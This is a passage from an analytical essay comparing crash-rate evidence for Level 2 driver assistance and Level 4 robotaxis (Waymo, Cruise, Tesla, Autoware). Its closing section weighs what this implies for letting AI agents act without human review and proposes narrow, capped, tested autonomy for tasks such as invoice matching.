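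The strongest result is that drivers looked away from the road more at Level 2, as the out-of-the-loop problem would suggest. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish only significant results) for gaze, but they did for side tasks, where the overall effect comes mostly from three simulator samples. Real-road studies may understate the problem, though, because nearly all of them had an experimenter in the car. In some of the studies, only drivers who were used to Level 2 did more side tasks, so the habit may also take longer to form than an experiment lasts.

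Supervising Level 2 automation wasn't clearly less work than driving, which is surprising, since relief from work is much of its appeal. Some studies found a higher workload at Level 2 and others found a lower one.

More glances away from the road don't necessarily mean more crashes, because the system may prevent enough of the driver's lapses to offset the hazards she notices late. That would explain how attention can get worse while crash rates barely change, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

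### Level 4: Waymo's record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with a serious injury and with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction, 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), was in injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections. No type of crash was significantly more common.

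Waymo has kept updating the comparison. For 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's safety page, which covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026, has these rates:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
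| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures for serious injuries depend on very few crashes. Electrek (2025) reported two in the first 56.7 million miles. An 85% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 13. If crashes occur independently, a count of two is compatible with a true average between 0.2 and 7.2, so the real reduction could have been between about 46% and 98%. The 95% reduction on Waymo's page implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which narrows the range to between 85% and 99%. Both ranges assume that the human benchmark is exact.

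The March figures also imply three serious crashes, so the rise from 94% to 95% reflects about 50 million more miles without another serious crash. Waymo could still revise that count, because it doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark is the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes per mile people drive in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

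Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data don't record it, and human crash rates are higher late at night. The company also chooses where to operate, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Quartz reported in July 2026 that analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars use only roads it has already mapped, and that critics want more evaluations that don't come from Waymo or its partners.

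The benchmark also includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re did the claims study with Waymo, so it isn't independent.

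### An independent analysis

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), provides the best outside check. Companies had to report trivial contacts that people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported.

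Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Crashes known to have caused injury were 81% less frequent.

These judgements are subjective, and the result depends on them. Counting all 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars would have put Waymo's rate above the human one. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which seems unlikely. They also found signs that the comparison favoured human drivers, since many of the Waymo crashes they kept had no recorded police involvement.

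About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But crashes without any injury were also 63% less frequent.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis operate. Waymo has a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers on either benchmark, with a reduction of 76% using IIHS's rates and 90% using its own.

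Neither analysis establishes much about deaths. Waymo's page counts them together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would be only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. Their analysis also relies on Waymo for the mileage, since no other operator publishes enough data to calculate a rate.

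### Other systems at Level 4

Waymo's record doesn't hold for every Level 4 system. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's.

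Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). Fortune calculated that this was four to eight times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because companies report minor contacts that people don't. Waymo is a fairer comparison, since its crash count includes minor contacts too. It had 372 crashes, or one every 134,000 miles. Tesla's rate was more than twice as high, though the cities, dates and reporting rules differ.

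*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result. It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a closed track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Two systems at the same SAE level can therefore differ in risk far more than Waymo differs from a human driver.

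### Why more authority can go with less risk

Automation can reduce risk even at the highest level in use. The evidence for Waymo is good enough to reject the claim that risk must rise at every step towards full automation, at least in driving. The comparison with new cars is especially relevant because it suggests that Waymo's taxis are safer than cars with modern driver assistance, not just older cars without it.

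But these results can't be joined into a single curve. The Level 2 studies compare privately owned cars with similar cars that lack the system, and Cicchino's main results are for freeways. Waymo's figures compare a professionally maintained taxi fleet with average drivers on city streets, and exclude freeways. Subtracting a Level 2 result from a Level 4 result therefore doesn't give the change in risk between the two levels. Even if the baselines matched, the shape of the curve would be unknown, because there are no rates for Level 3 and no cars at Level 5.

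The data also do not show that removing the driver made the cars safer. Suppose a Level 2 system makes dangerous mistakes once every 1,000 miles on average and the driver catches 99.9% of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. If the driver looks at her phone more and catches only 99.5%, it crashes five times as often. With no driver, a car with the same software crashes 1,000 times every million miles. In this example, a Level 4 car is safer than the Level 2 car with the attentive driver only if its software makes dangerous mistakes less than a thousandth as often.

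In Srivastava and Sah's loss formula, removing the driver raises the propagation probability, but Waymo more than makes up for this by failing much less often. Waymo assesses each version of its software before letting it operate on public roads without a human driver, so its record describes a system that received this authority only after passing the company's own review. Autoware.Universe is closer to what happens when someone gives the same authority to a system that hasn't been shown to be ready for it.

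The cleanest test would compare the same car and software with and without a supervising driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* comes close to this, and reports that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. But companies use safety drivers mainly for software they don't yet trust, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software's authority from the effect of its quality.

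### From cars to general-purpose agents

The argument for applying this to AI agents starts with the weakness of human supervision. At Level 2, a person has to watch a machine that is nearly always right, much like someone who approves hundreds of an agent's commands. If approval becomes a formality, an agent designed to be safe without it could be less risky than a worse agent that depends on it. Waymo's results show that engineers can build a system that is safe without supervision for a difficult task with lives at stake.

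People also make mistakes in office work, as they do in driving, so an unreviewed agent that makes fewer could reduce net risk.

The case against is stronger for current agents. Waymo's cars do one task on streets the company has mapped, and the company can refuse trips outside that area. A general-purpose agent may book a flight and then edit a payroll database, and a low error rate on bookings is weak evidence of a low error rate on payroll edits.

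Agents have also had much less testing of the relevant kind. Even after 271 million miles, it is hard to draw conclusions about Waymo's fatal crashes. Agents run a great many tasks, but developers don't publish how often those tasks cause harm, and a new model may behave quite differently from the one it replaces. Waymo also updates its software, but the task and the definition of a crash stay the same, so its safety record builds up across updates, unlike an agent's.

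A car crash is also easy to notice and usually harms only the people nearby, whereas an agent's mistake can stay hidden for weeks, and an attacker can cause one on purpose. When the right action is unclear, an automated car can often stop, although that isn't always safe. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymos blocked first responders during a shooting, a kind of harm that crash rates don't include. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files, the result may be worse than if it had finished or never started.

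The comparison works better for narrow agents. A company could let an agent match invoices to orders in one system, with a cap on each payment, and have it pass anything unusual to a person. Before removing the reviewer, the company could run the agent under full review and compare its errors per 10,000 invoices with the clerks' on similar invoices. The agent would then be roughly a Level 4 system for invoices, and its safety record would apply only to the kind of invoices it had been tested on.
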